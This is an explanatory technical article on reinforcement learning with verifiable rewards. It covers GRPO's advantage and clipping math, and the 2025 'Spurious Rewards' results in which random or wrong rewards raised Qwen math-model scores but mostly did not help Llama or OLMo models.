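# Performance gains from random and spurious rewards in reinforcement learning of language models

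## How reward training works, and what was believed before May 2025

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempts at a problem, such as a math question. The program scores each attempt, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use RLVR to build "reasoning" models, which write out long solutions before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the best-known early examples.

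In May 2025 a team centred on the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI reported that reward training could appear to work on one family of models even when the rewards were meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards assigned by coin flip, and its accuracy on a standard math test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. On models from other developers, the same meaningless rewards mostly had no effect or did harm. The paper calls a reward spurious if it has little, no or negative correlation with correctness. This section explains why the result surprised people by describing what the training algorithm does with a reward and what researchers in early 2025 thought the reward was for.

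### From rollouts to weights

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers call the model that assigns these probabilities the policy, and they call one complete sampled response a rollout.

Most studies of spurious rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced in February 2024. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate a response's expected score. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with the other responses to the same problem. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt for this reason. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt, scored them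 with a learned reward model, and raised its 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH test from 46.8% to 51.7%.

The comparison within the group yields a number called the advantage. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. A positive advantage means that training will make the rollout more likely, a negative one that training will make it less likely. The algorithm then changes the model's weights, written $\theta$, so as to increase

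$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\Big)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th rollout, $|y_i|$ its length in tokens, and $t$ a position in it. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ and over rollouts from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy as it stood when it generated them. The ratio

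$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

compares the probability that the current policy $\pi_\theta$ gives to token $t$, after the prompt and all earlier tokens, with the probability that token had at sampling time. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage. A muddled line in the middle of a correct solution therefore gets the same upward push as the lines that did the work.

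The clip term limits how far a single batch of rollouts can change any one token's probability. It replaces a ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer of those two bounds. Shao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, so if a token had probability 0.50 in a rollout with positive advantage, the update can raise it to 0.60. Beyond that, the min selects the clipped value, which is constant, so the token contributes no further gradient until the model samples again. With a negative advantage, the update can lower the probability to 0.40.

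Clipping matters only when the algorithm takes several gradient steps on one batch, because every ratio equals 1 on the first step. *DeepSeekMath* took one step per batch. Shao and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts for each of 64 prompts and split the 1,024 rollouts into mini-batches of 128, so they took eight steps per batch.

Implementations differ in two other ways. *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, but Shao and colleagues set this penalty to zero. The formula above averages within each response first, but most software libraries now average over all tokens in the group, according to *PrAg-PO* (2026).

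### Four rollouts and a coin

Suppose the model attempts a problem four times and gets it right on the first and last attempts, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which makes the advantages +1, −1, −1, +1. (Some software divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation, which gives ±0.87 and changes no signs.) Training then makes whatever the first and fourth solutions share, and the other two lack, a little more likely. On a single problem that could be anything, including a turn of phrase. Over thousands of problems, positive advantages repeatedly favor correctness and the habits that go with it. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the rewards are identical and the algorithm treats every advantage as zero.

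Now keep the same four responses and let a coin decide. If it lands heads, tails, tails, heads, the rewards are again 1, 0, 0, 1, the advantages are again +1, −1, −1, +1, and the update to the weights is identical. Nothing in the algorithm registers that the rewards are noise. The difference shows only in the average over possible flips, of which there are sixteen, all equally likely. Consider what the first rollout receives:

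| Heads among the four flips | Number of outcomes | Advantages of rollout 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 2 | 0 each time | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | +1.73 once, −0.58 three times | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +1 three times, −1 three times | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | +0.58 three times, −1.73 once | 0 |

When rewards are random, the expected advantage is zero regardless of the quality of the response. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, prove that when a fair coin flip decides each reward, the advantage is distributed symmetrically around zero for any group size. Shao and colleagues give a shorter argument that also covers a biased coin. The formula subtracts the mean, so the advantages within a group always sum to zero. If the rewards do not depend on the responses, every rollout has the same expected advantage, which must therefore be zero.

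The gradient follows. Without the clip, each token contributes its advantage times $\nabla_\theta\rho$, the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that token more likely. A coin flip is independent of the text, so the average of the product splits into a product of averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla_\theta\rho]=\mathbb{E}[A]\cdot\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\rho]=0$$

With correct rewards this step fails, because the advantage and the text are related, and that relation is the whole training signal.

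Random rewards would be expected to leave accuracy flat. When a model is usually right, a coin flip rewards mostly right answers, but Shao and colleagues point out that most of the answers it penalizes are right too, and subtracting the mean makes the two effects cancel on average. Individual updates are not zero, so accuracy might wander, and perhaps fall as the noise accumulates, but it should not climb steadily. The proof covers only the unclipped objective, and once clipping is active the expected gradient need not vanish.

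### The models and the tests

Shao and colleagues trained ten models from four families. In the model names, "B" stands for billions of parameters. A base model has only been through pretraining, the first phase, in which it learns to predict text. Models labeled "Instruct" or "SFT" were trained further on example responses.

| Family | Developer | Versions | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | Alibaba | 1.5B, 7B | September 2024 |
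| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 1.5B, 7B | December 2024 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 3.2-3B and 3.1-8B, each as base and Instruct | July 2024 |
| OLMo 2 | Allen Institute for AI | 7B, 7B-SFT | January 2025 |

Qwen2.5-Math models are Qwen2.5 models with extra mathematical training. By early 2025 they had become the default choice for academic work on RLVR, because they were strong at math for their size and needed little enough compute to train repeatedly (one of Shao and colleagues' runs took about a day on eight A100 chips). Much of what the field believed about RLVR in general therefore rested on results from Qwen models. OLMo 2 is useful because its training data is public, so researchers can in principle trace a behavior back to its source.

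The tests all consist of math problems with checkable answers. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems published in 2021. AMC problems come from the American Mathematics Competitions for high schools, and the most commonly used version, from 2023, has 40 questions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is harder and has 30 questions a year, with the 2024 and 2025 editions used as separate tests. Shao and colleagues report accuracy on a single attempt per problem (pass@1) for MATH-500 and average over eight attempts for the others. One question is worth 0.2 points on MATH-500 and 3.3 points on an AIME, so a gain of three or four points on an AIME is weak evidence of improvement. An advantage of AIME 2025 is that its questions postdate the knowledge cutoff of all ten models.

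### What researchers thought the reward was doing

On the more common account, the model learns new ways of reasoning from the correctness signal. It tries many solutions, the checker picks out those that work, and the model gradually acquires ways of reasoning that it lacked, so good labels are the scarce resource. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025) started from this view. It described reinforcement learning as essential to long chains of reasoning, but severely limited in scale by its reliance on labelled data. The account also had a strong precedent in games. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, in remarks that appear in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, pointed to DeepMind's Go and chess agents, which learned to play beyond human level from reward alone, provided the signal was clean enough.

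The competing account held that models acquire their abilities in pretraining and that reinforcement learning only brings them out. Lambert, who writes Interconnects and is a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, calls this the "Elicitation Theory" of post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining). Shao and colleagues describe it as a nascent hypothesis and cite half a dozen earlier papers in its favour, the oldest on machine translation. Some of the evidence came from sampling base models many times, which showed that they could already solve much of what the trained models solved. Other evidence came from the style of the models' answers. Base Qwen models "recheck" and "rethink" their work before any reinforcement learning, so the appearance of such phrases after training is weak evidence that training added a new ability.

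Two terms help distinguish these accounts. Amplification is training that makes an existing behavior more frequent. Reward-directed learning is improvement that depends on the reward separating better responses from worse ones. A single training run can involve both, since a correct reward may improve a model by making a good existing behavior more common. Improvement under correct rewards therefore doesn't distinguish between the accounts. Researchers can learn more by degrading the reward and measuring how much of the gain remains.

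Elicitation could be an accurate description of academic experiments but not of the largest models. Lambert accepted that much small-scale open work on RLVR was partly about formatting, but he expected larger runs to teach new behavior. He guessed that post-training took 1–3% of total compute for o1 and 10–30% for its successor, o3.

### Labels by majority vote

Two papers from April 2025 degraded the reward in different ways. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), Zuo and colleagues' method, trains the model on the test questions without their answers. The model generates 64 responses to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A GRPO update then uses 32 of the responses, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. TTRL repeats this majority vote as the model changes, so the labels can improve along with the model.

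Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, according to a June 2025 revision of the paper. Its learning curve on MATH-500 was close to that of a run trained with the true answers. The method also helped models outside the Qwen family, though less. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1-8B rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and a Mistral model gained nothing on AIME.

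The training must do more than teach the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by majority vote. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single-attempt accuracy after training was more than 20 points above its majority-vote accuracy before training.

Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call "Lucky Hit", for success on hard problems. Early in training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the voted labels were right, but 92% of the individual rewards were. For example, if ten responses to a problem are all wrong, two of them might answer 25 while the other eight each give a different number. The vote then makes 25 the label. The other eight answers correctly receive 0, so 80% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

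I think this statistic is weaker support than it looks, because in the example the two responses ending in 25 each have an advantage of +2 and the other eight each have −0.5.

The update makes only a wrong answer more likely. Later work on TTRL describes this failure. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which a popular wrong answer receives the reward and its share of the vote grows from round to round. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that on complex tasks the majority may reflect a systematic error.

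TTRL probably works where the majority vote is right often enough to be informative. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 45.4 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 16.8 points on the hardest. TTRL weakened the case that reward training needs human labels, but it did much less to weaken the case that training needs an informative reward, because a competent model's majority vote correlates with the correct answer.

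### One training problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training data to a single labeled problem. To choose it, they first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,209 problems and ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during training. They then restarted from the base model and trained it on one high-ranking problem, copied 128 times to fill a batch, with eight rollouts per copy.

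Training on the best single problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, and the average over six math tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on all 1,209 problems gave 73.6% and 35.9%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained less from either. Its six-test average rose from 17.5% to 19.0% with one problem and to 19.8% with the full set. A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that a single well-chosen math problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology.

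A single problem seems unlikely to teach a model mathematics, especially one the model can nearly solve already. One of the most effective examples asks for a wind speed and reduces to finding the cube root of 2048, about 12.7. The base model reached 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts. Training accuracy on the single problem levelled off within 100 steps, while test accuracy kept rising for well over a thousand. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain to format fixing, in which the model learns to give its answer in the form the checker expects. They find that this also holds for training on the full dataset.

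They also varied the label on the wind problem, for which the dataset's official answer, 12.8, is slightly inaccurate. Some of these runs included an entropy term, which pushes the model to spread its probability over more tokens and needs no reward. The results below are from the revised version of the paper. They all come from runs with the entropy term, a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero.

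| Label on the wind problem | MATH-500 after training |
|---|---|
| 12.8, the dataset's answer | 74.8% |
| 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4% |
| 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| 929725, an absurd answer | 64.4% |
| No reward, the other three terms kept | 65.4% |

Every row is a large improvement on the base score of 36.0%, including the one without any reward, where the entropy term alone gave 63.4%. The absurd label scored nearly the same as no reward, as the arithmetic of GRPO implies, because every advantage is zero if no rollout ever matches the label. A wrong label that the model could match did worse than no reward. A roughly correct label produced a total gain of nearly forty points, about ten more than the model gained without one.

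## The 2025 report: random and wrong rewards raise math scores on Qwen models

While Wang and colleagues changed the label on a single problem, Shao and colleagues changed the reward across a whole training set. They based the reward on signals ranging from correct answers to a coin flip, and repeated the experiment on ten models with the same training settings.

### Five ways to reward a response

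Each reward is either 1 or 0. The rules for awarding it were as follows:

| Reward | A response receives 1 if |
|---|---|
| Ground truth | its final answer matches the dataset's answer |
| Majority vote | its final answer matches the most common of 64 answers sampled before training |
| Format | it contains at least one non-empty boxed expression |
| Incorrect label | its final answer matches a chosen wrong answer |
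| Random | a coin flip comes up heads (probability 0.5) |

The LaTeX command `\boxed{}` draws the box around the final answer. Qwen2.5-Math's standard instructions include using this box, so the model gets the format reward for following instructions, whether or not its mathematics is correct.

Shao and colleagues wanted wrong labels that a model might plausibly produce. They labeled every training problem by majority vote over sampled responses and kept only the problems on which the vote was wrong. For example, if the true answer to a problem is 12 but most sampled responses end in 15, the problem is kept with 15 as its label. If six of sixteen rollouts then answer 15, each of those six has an advantage of +1.29. The other ten each have −0.77, including any that answer 12, so the update discourages a correct solution as much as a nonsensical one.

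This procedure changes the problems as well as the labels. Ground-truth training covers the full dataset, while incorrect-label training covers only problems that the labeling model tends to get wrong. The labeling model may also have differed from the model being trained, since Shao and colleagues released an incorrect-label set from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why wrong labels might still help. First, many wrong answers are close to the right ones, so a response can match the label after mostly sound reasoning. Second, a response can't match any label unless the checker can extract an answer from it, so the reward works partly as a format reward. In slides on the paper, they add that a few of the "wrong" labels are variants of the correct answer that the answer extractor failed to recognize.

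These reasons are consistent with how advantages accumulate. A wrong answer is specific to its problem, so learning to give it on one problem has no effect on the next. Across thousands of problems, the rewarded responses mainly share a readable final answer and a conventional method, and training can strengthen those habits without strengthening any particular mistake. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the wrong label was the same every time, which may be why training with it did worse than no reward.

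The gain from the random reward is harder to explain. According to Interconnects, it is the only reward whose advantages are independent of what the model writes. The other four all reward something in the response, even if only a boxed expression, so gains under them could have ordinary explanations. A gain under the random reward has to come from chance or from the training algorithm.

### The training runs

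The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a public dataset that an earlier project used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model sampled 16 responses per problem at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unaltered, and the learning rate stayed constant at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The objective used a clip bound of 0.2 and had no drift penalty or entropy term, so only the reward could distinguish one response from another. Over 300 steps of 64 problems each, a model received 19,200 problems, counting repeats, and wrote about 307,000 responses.

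Shao and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-Math models with the default system prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. They gave the other models only the question. Each final score is an average over the last ten training steps, while the starting score comes from a single test before training. On MATH-500 the models answered at temperature 0, always choosing the most probable token. Shao and colleagues warn that the scores are still not exactly repeatable, because the type of GPU and the batch size can change what a model generates.

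### Scores on Qwen2.5-Math

Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a figure that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu dispute in a critique of the baselines in several such papers. All five rewards raised the score substantially, with gains visible within the first 50 steps. The middle column below comes from a breakdown of the model's answers halfway through training.

| Reward | Gain at step 150 | Gain after 300 steps | Final score |
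|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | +28.8 | +29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | +27.0 | +27.1 | 76.5% |
| Incorrect label | +24.2 | +24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | +15.6 | +21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | +22.0 | +13.8 | 63.2% |

The random reward produced almost three quarters of the ground-truth gain, and the incorrect-label reward produced more than four fifths. A score from a single 500-question test has a standard error of about two points at these accuracies, so small differences in the table mean little, and the ground-truth and majority-vote runs are hard to tell apart. The five-point gap between the ground-truth and incorrect-label runs amounts to 25 questions.

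Three of the rewards reached their full gain by step 150. Scores with the random reward rose more slowly and were still rising in the second half of training. Scores with the format reward fell by about eight points after the midpoint. Once nearly every response contains a box, most groups have identical rewards and therefore zero advantages, so the format reward soon provides little training signal. That would explain a plateau but not a decline. The ranking of the random and format rewards depends on when training stops, so the finding that random beats format is not reliable.

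The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which started at 36.2%, also improved under all five rewards, but with random rewards it began to improve only after 100 steps and gained just 4.9 points on AMC. Shao and colleagues describe the AMC results for both models as broadly similar to those on MATH-500. They also report that the 7B model improved when the coin was biased, and that it used code-style reasoning (writing Python and predicting the output) more as its scores rose.

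On AIME 2024, training with ground-truth rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.3 points. Format rewards raised it by 10.3 points, and incorrect-label and random rewards each raised it by 10.2, or about three questions. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' knowledge cutoffs, most of the benefit of spurious rewards disappeared. Rewards other than ground truth changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and ground-truth rewards kept a clear advantage.

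Shao and colleagues suspect that the 2025 questions are less similar to what Qwen learned in pretraining, leaving less knowledge for a spurious reward to bring out. Another possibility, which later researchers tested directly, is that the pretraining data included the 2024 questions. In either case, the comparison is the paper's best evidence that a correct reward helps this model in a way that noise doesn't. The evidence is weak because it depends on thirty questions, and gains on AIME 2025 were smaller for every reward, including the correct one.

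### Eight other models

The other eight models went through the same training with the same five rewards. The pattern differed sharply by family:

| Model | MATH-500 before training | Clear gains from |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | every reward except random |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | every reward except random |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | ground truth, majority vote |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | ground truth |
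| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | ground truth |

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved even with incorrect labels. Shao and colleagues do not claim that the random reward consistently improved these models, and they report that it was the only reward that failed to do so on AIME. They note that smaller models were less likely to benefit from it, and conjecture that larger models retain more from pretraining that the random reward can bring out. The paper's best-known result, improvement from random rewards, therefore applies mainly to the math-specialized models, while incorrect labels and rewards for boxed answers worked on a wider range of Qwen models.

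Some of the improvement in Qwen2.5-1.5B may come from how it presents its answers. Its prompt did not ask for a boxed answer, and its starting score of 3.0% is more likely to reflect answers in an unreadable form than an ability to solve only 15 of the 500 problems. But OLMo2-7B, which was also given only the questions, started very low too, at 9.0%, and the format reward did not help it, so a low starting score does not guarantee that such a reward will improve a model's results.

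Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with the two rewards that carry information about correctness. On the other three Llama models (3.1-8B, 3.2-3B and 3.2-3B-Instruct), spurious rewards generally did not raise scores and sometimes lowered them. Both OLMo models' scores stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards, although OLMo2-7B-SFT lost accuracy in some runs with format or incorrect-label rewards.

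Majority voting did not help OLMo2-7B either, probably because the model initially solves only 9% of MATH-500. Its majority answer would often be wrong, so the majority-vote reward would act as an incorrect-label reward on much of the training set. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts with four times that accuracy, so its majority answers should be right more often.

AIME adds little to this comparison. Only the two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved notably on it with any reward. The other five models did not improve notably even when rewarded for correct answers, so their lack of notable gains from spurious rewards is uninformative.

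Shao and colleagues attribute the resemblance within families to similar pretraining data. That is plausible, but the ten models provide fewer than ten independent comparisons because they come from four families, two of which, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, are closely related. The families also differ in mathematical ability and in how they respond to a question without instructions. All ten models used the same training settings, which may not have been the best for each.

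The negative results therefore apply to particular models and settings. Later work has narrowed their scope, and in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), coin-flip rewards raised the held-out accuracy of a version of OLMo 2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%.

### Re-testing majority votes and single examples

Most of the evidence for the two methods from April 2025, TTRL and training on one example, had come from Qwen models. Shao and colleagues applied both methods to all ten of their models. On Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, the methods worked about as well as ground-truth rewards. On the other families, they often produced no improvement, with a few exceptions.

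The TTRL re-test used Zuo and colleagues' code and hyperparameters, without an extensive search for settings that suited the new models. Its scores are not directly comparable with those of the majority-vote reward, because the majority-vote runs, unlike TTRL, used problems separate from the test questions and fixed the labels in advance. The re-test shows that TTRL is much less reliable outside the Qwen family, but not that it fails there, since Zuo and colleagues had success with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

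The one-example re-test differed more from the original. Shao and colleagues left out the entropy term, partly for stability and partly to match their other runs, and used the same training problem for every model. Wang and colleagues had suggested that different models may need different problems, but testing many would have taken a lot of compute. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 26.0 points, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 13.2 points, rising from 41.6% to 54.8%.

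When Shao and colleagues tested the version of Qwen2.5-7B that Wang and colleagues had trained, it scored 71.2%. The difference of 16.4 points is larger than the whole gain in the re-test, and Shao and colleagues attribute it to the difference in setup. If such changes can lower a Qwen model's score this much, they could also explain some of the failures on Llama and OLMo. However, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved only slightly even with Wang and colleagues' original method.

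### Models that had already been through reinforcement learning

Shao and colleagues also tried ground-truth, format and random rewards on three models that their developers had already trained with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly improved with any of these rewards, even ground truth. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, the Allen Institute's further-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, behaved much like that model. It made small gains on MATH-500 with ground-truth rewards, clearly more than with the spurious ones.

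The report conjectures that the two Qwen models were saturated, meaning that they had already gained from earlier training what this kind of training could add. If so, random rewards quickly gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B something that its developer's post-training also provides. The experiment can't confirm this, because correct and random rewards can't be compared on a model that has stopped responding to correct rewards. It does show that the starting point matters within a model family as well as between families, since the large gains came from base models, which developers had not yet tuned to answer questions.

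### From the May post to the 2026 revision

The team released the paper on May 27, 2025, with a blog post in which Shao, Li and colleagues promised gains of 15–20 points or more on MATH-500 from each spurious reward. A preprint followed on June 12. The gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B vary between Lambert's announcement in Interconnects, the abstract of the May paper as Chandak and colleagues quote it, and the June preprint:

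| Reward | Interconnects, May | Abstract, May | Preprint, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | +24.6 | +28.8 | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | +23.2 | +26.5 | +27.1 |
| One example | +21.4 | +24.4 | +26.0 |
| Incorrect label | +21.2 | +24.6 | +24.1 |
| Random | +15.8 | +21.4 | +21.4 |
| Format | +19.8 | +16.4 | +13.8 |

The main result holds in every column, but the size of an individual gain is less certain than a figure such as 21.4 implies. The format reward's gain shrank with each version and ended below the range in the blog post. Training length may partly explain this, since Shao and colleagues gave scores after 150 steps in the May paper's main figure and after 300 in June. It cannot explain everything, because the random reward has the same gain in the May abstract and the June preprint, even though June's breakdown puts it at only 15.6 points at step 150.

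The June preprint also added tests with different prompts. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, reported that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise the untrained model's score by 19.4 points.

The larger change in the revision of February 25, 2026 is that the abstract presents clipping as the explanation for the gains from random rewards. Shao and colleagues argue there that a bias in GRPO's clip term can amplify behavior that was already common after pretraining, even when the reward carries no information. Lambert had already suspected clipping in May, and the June preprint included a derivation and experiments that supported the idea. But the preprint called this account a conjecture, allowed for other factors, and left the exact mechanism to future work in its abstract. In the revision, Shao and colleagues also say more plainly that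 large gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning takes the same position. In its lay summary, Shao and colleagues recommend that researchers test new methods on several model families and run spurious rewards as a control. This control is useful whatever explains the gains from spurious rewards, because if a random reward produces most of a new reward's gain on the same model, that gain is poor evidence for the new reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and treats the question as open.

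## What changed in the answers: more code-style reasoning

Shao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers before and after training to find out what the model did differently when it scored higher on MATH-500. The most noticeable change was that the trained model wrote Python in far more of its solutions, although it could not run the code. Shao and colleagues argue that the model already tended to write code before training, and that much of the gain from spurious rewards came from doing so more often. Their data support part of this claim, but answers without any code also improved a great deal.

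### Python with no interpreter

One MATH-500 problem asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts in prose by substituting the coordinates into the distance formula. It then writes a short Python program, whose main line is `distance = math.sqrt(dx**2 + dy**2)`, followed by "output: 10.816653826391969". The model had no interpreter, so it predicted this output token by token. The number matches the true value, √117, to fourteen decimal places. The model then returns to prose, rewrites √117 as √(9·13), and gives the correct answer, 3√13.

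The program contributes little in this example, since the exact answer comes from the algebra after it. Shao and colleagues still count the response as code-style reasoning, because their test is whether a response contains the string "python". That test is easy to apply to thousands of responses, but it doesn't distinguish solutions that depend on a program from those that merely mention Python.

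In another example, the model was asked to convert 999 to base six. It wrote a conversion program and predicted the output 4323, but the right answer is 4343. When Shao and colleagues changed the number to 1000, 998 and 100, the model wrote similar programs and got all three right. They then reworded the question to ask how to express 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5, and the model wrote no code. It solved the reworded question for 999 and 998 but failed for 100. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that the wording of a question can trigger code writing, whether or not a program would help.

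Shao and colleagues conjecture that the model saw many code-assisted solutions in pretraining. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks Qwen's developers may have used solutions produced with real tools, possibly for questions that repeat the text of MATH problems with different numbers. He reports that on one calculation OpenAI's o3 was correct to about eight decimal places without code, while a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model went wrong at the fourth. He says nobody can be sure where the habit came from without seeing the training data.

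### Where code goes with correct answers

Before any reinforcement learning, four of the models wrote code on MATH-500:

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

Shao and colleagues report Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on answers without code as 28.0% in their text but 35.0% in a table. Only 28.0% is consistent with the model's overall score of 49.4%. The 35.0% may be a mistake, since it is also the share of answers without code.

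Both Qwen2.5-Math models were much more accurate when they wrote code. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT were less accurate when they did, and Shao and colleagues call them "Bad-Code" models. The evidence for that label is weak for OLMo2-7B-SFT. It wrote code in all but ten of its 500 answers, so its 40.0% accuracy without code is based on four correct answers out of ten. The evidence is somewhat better for Qwen2.5-7B, which gave 39 answers without code, 24 of them correct.

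Qwen2.5-1.5B, OLMo2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct never wrote code on the test. The proposed explanation, which centers on this difference between families, is that an uninformative reward can help only if the model already has a useful habit for training to strengthen.

The 33-point gap for Qwen2.5-Math-7B does not by itself show that code improves its answers. Code use was left to the model, so the two accuracies come from different problems. If the model tended to write code on easier problems, the same gap could appear even if the code didn't help.

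### Code use during training

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code rose from 65% to about 90% within the first 15 training steps with every reward except the random one. With random rewards it rose more gradually, eventually reaching 95.6%. Accuracy also rose, and Shao and colleagues report that it correlated strongly with code use. This is weak evidence that one caused the other, because any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated.

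With correct rewards, the use of code instead rose sharply at first and then fell, while the model became more accurate when it answered in plain language. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning more from the correct labels than which style to use.

Unlike the math model, which wrote more code, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote less after training with ground-truth, majority-vote or incorrect-label rewards. For OLMo2-7B-SFT, only ground-truth and majority-vote rewards reduced the use of code. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found a similar pattern when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on logic puzzles. Ground-truth rewards reduced the use of code, while format and random rewards had no significant effect. The paper suggests that correct rewards can shift a model from an old way of reasoning to a more natural one.

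Incorrect labels could steer Qwen2.5-7B towards plain-language reasoning, its better style, possibly because plain-language answers more often ended in something the checker could read and so matched even a wrong label more often. Random rewards do not depend on the answer, so they cannot favor one style in this way, and they were the only ones that did not clearly improve this model.

### The problems behind the gain

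To relate reasoning style to accuracy, Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems by whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code before training and whether it did at step 150. In their chart for the random run, three of the group sizes do not add up to the totals and instead match the sizes in the chart for incorrect labels. The sizes below are the ones that fit both the totals and the reported accuracies.

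| Style before → after random rewards | Problems | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 268 | 164 | 155 | −9 |
| Code → language | 57 | 34 | 41 | +7 |
| Language → code | 142 | 34 | 98 | +64 |
| Language → language | 33 | 15 | 31 | +16 |
| All | 500 | 247 | 325 | +78 |

The model switched from plain language to code on 142 problems, which account for 64 of the 78 additional correct answers (82%). It had solved 24% of these problems in plain language and solved 69% with code. This makes it unlikely that code had seemed more accurate mainly because the model used it on easier problems, since the model should then have kept failing on the harder ones after switching. On problems where it used code both times, it did slightly worse, but the net loss of nine correct answers could be chance.

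The same calculation for the other rewards gives these changes in the number of correct answers. Averaged over the five rewards, the results agree with the percentages Shao and colleagues report.

| Reward | Answers with code at step 150 | Code → code | Code → language | Language → code | Language → language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 47% | +14 | +32 | +36 | +62 | +144 |
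| Majority vote | 72% | +24 | +14 | +68 | +29 | +135 |
| Incorrect label | 86% | +28 | +4 | +71 | +18 | +121 |
| Format | 93% | +21 | −2 | +83 | +8 | +110 |
| Random | 82% | −9 | +7 | +64 | +16 | +78 |

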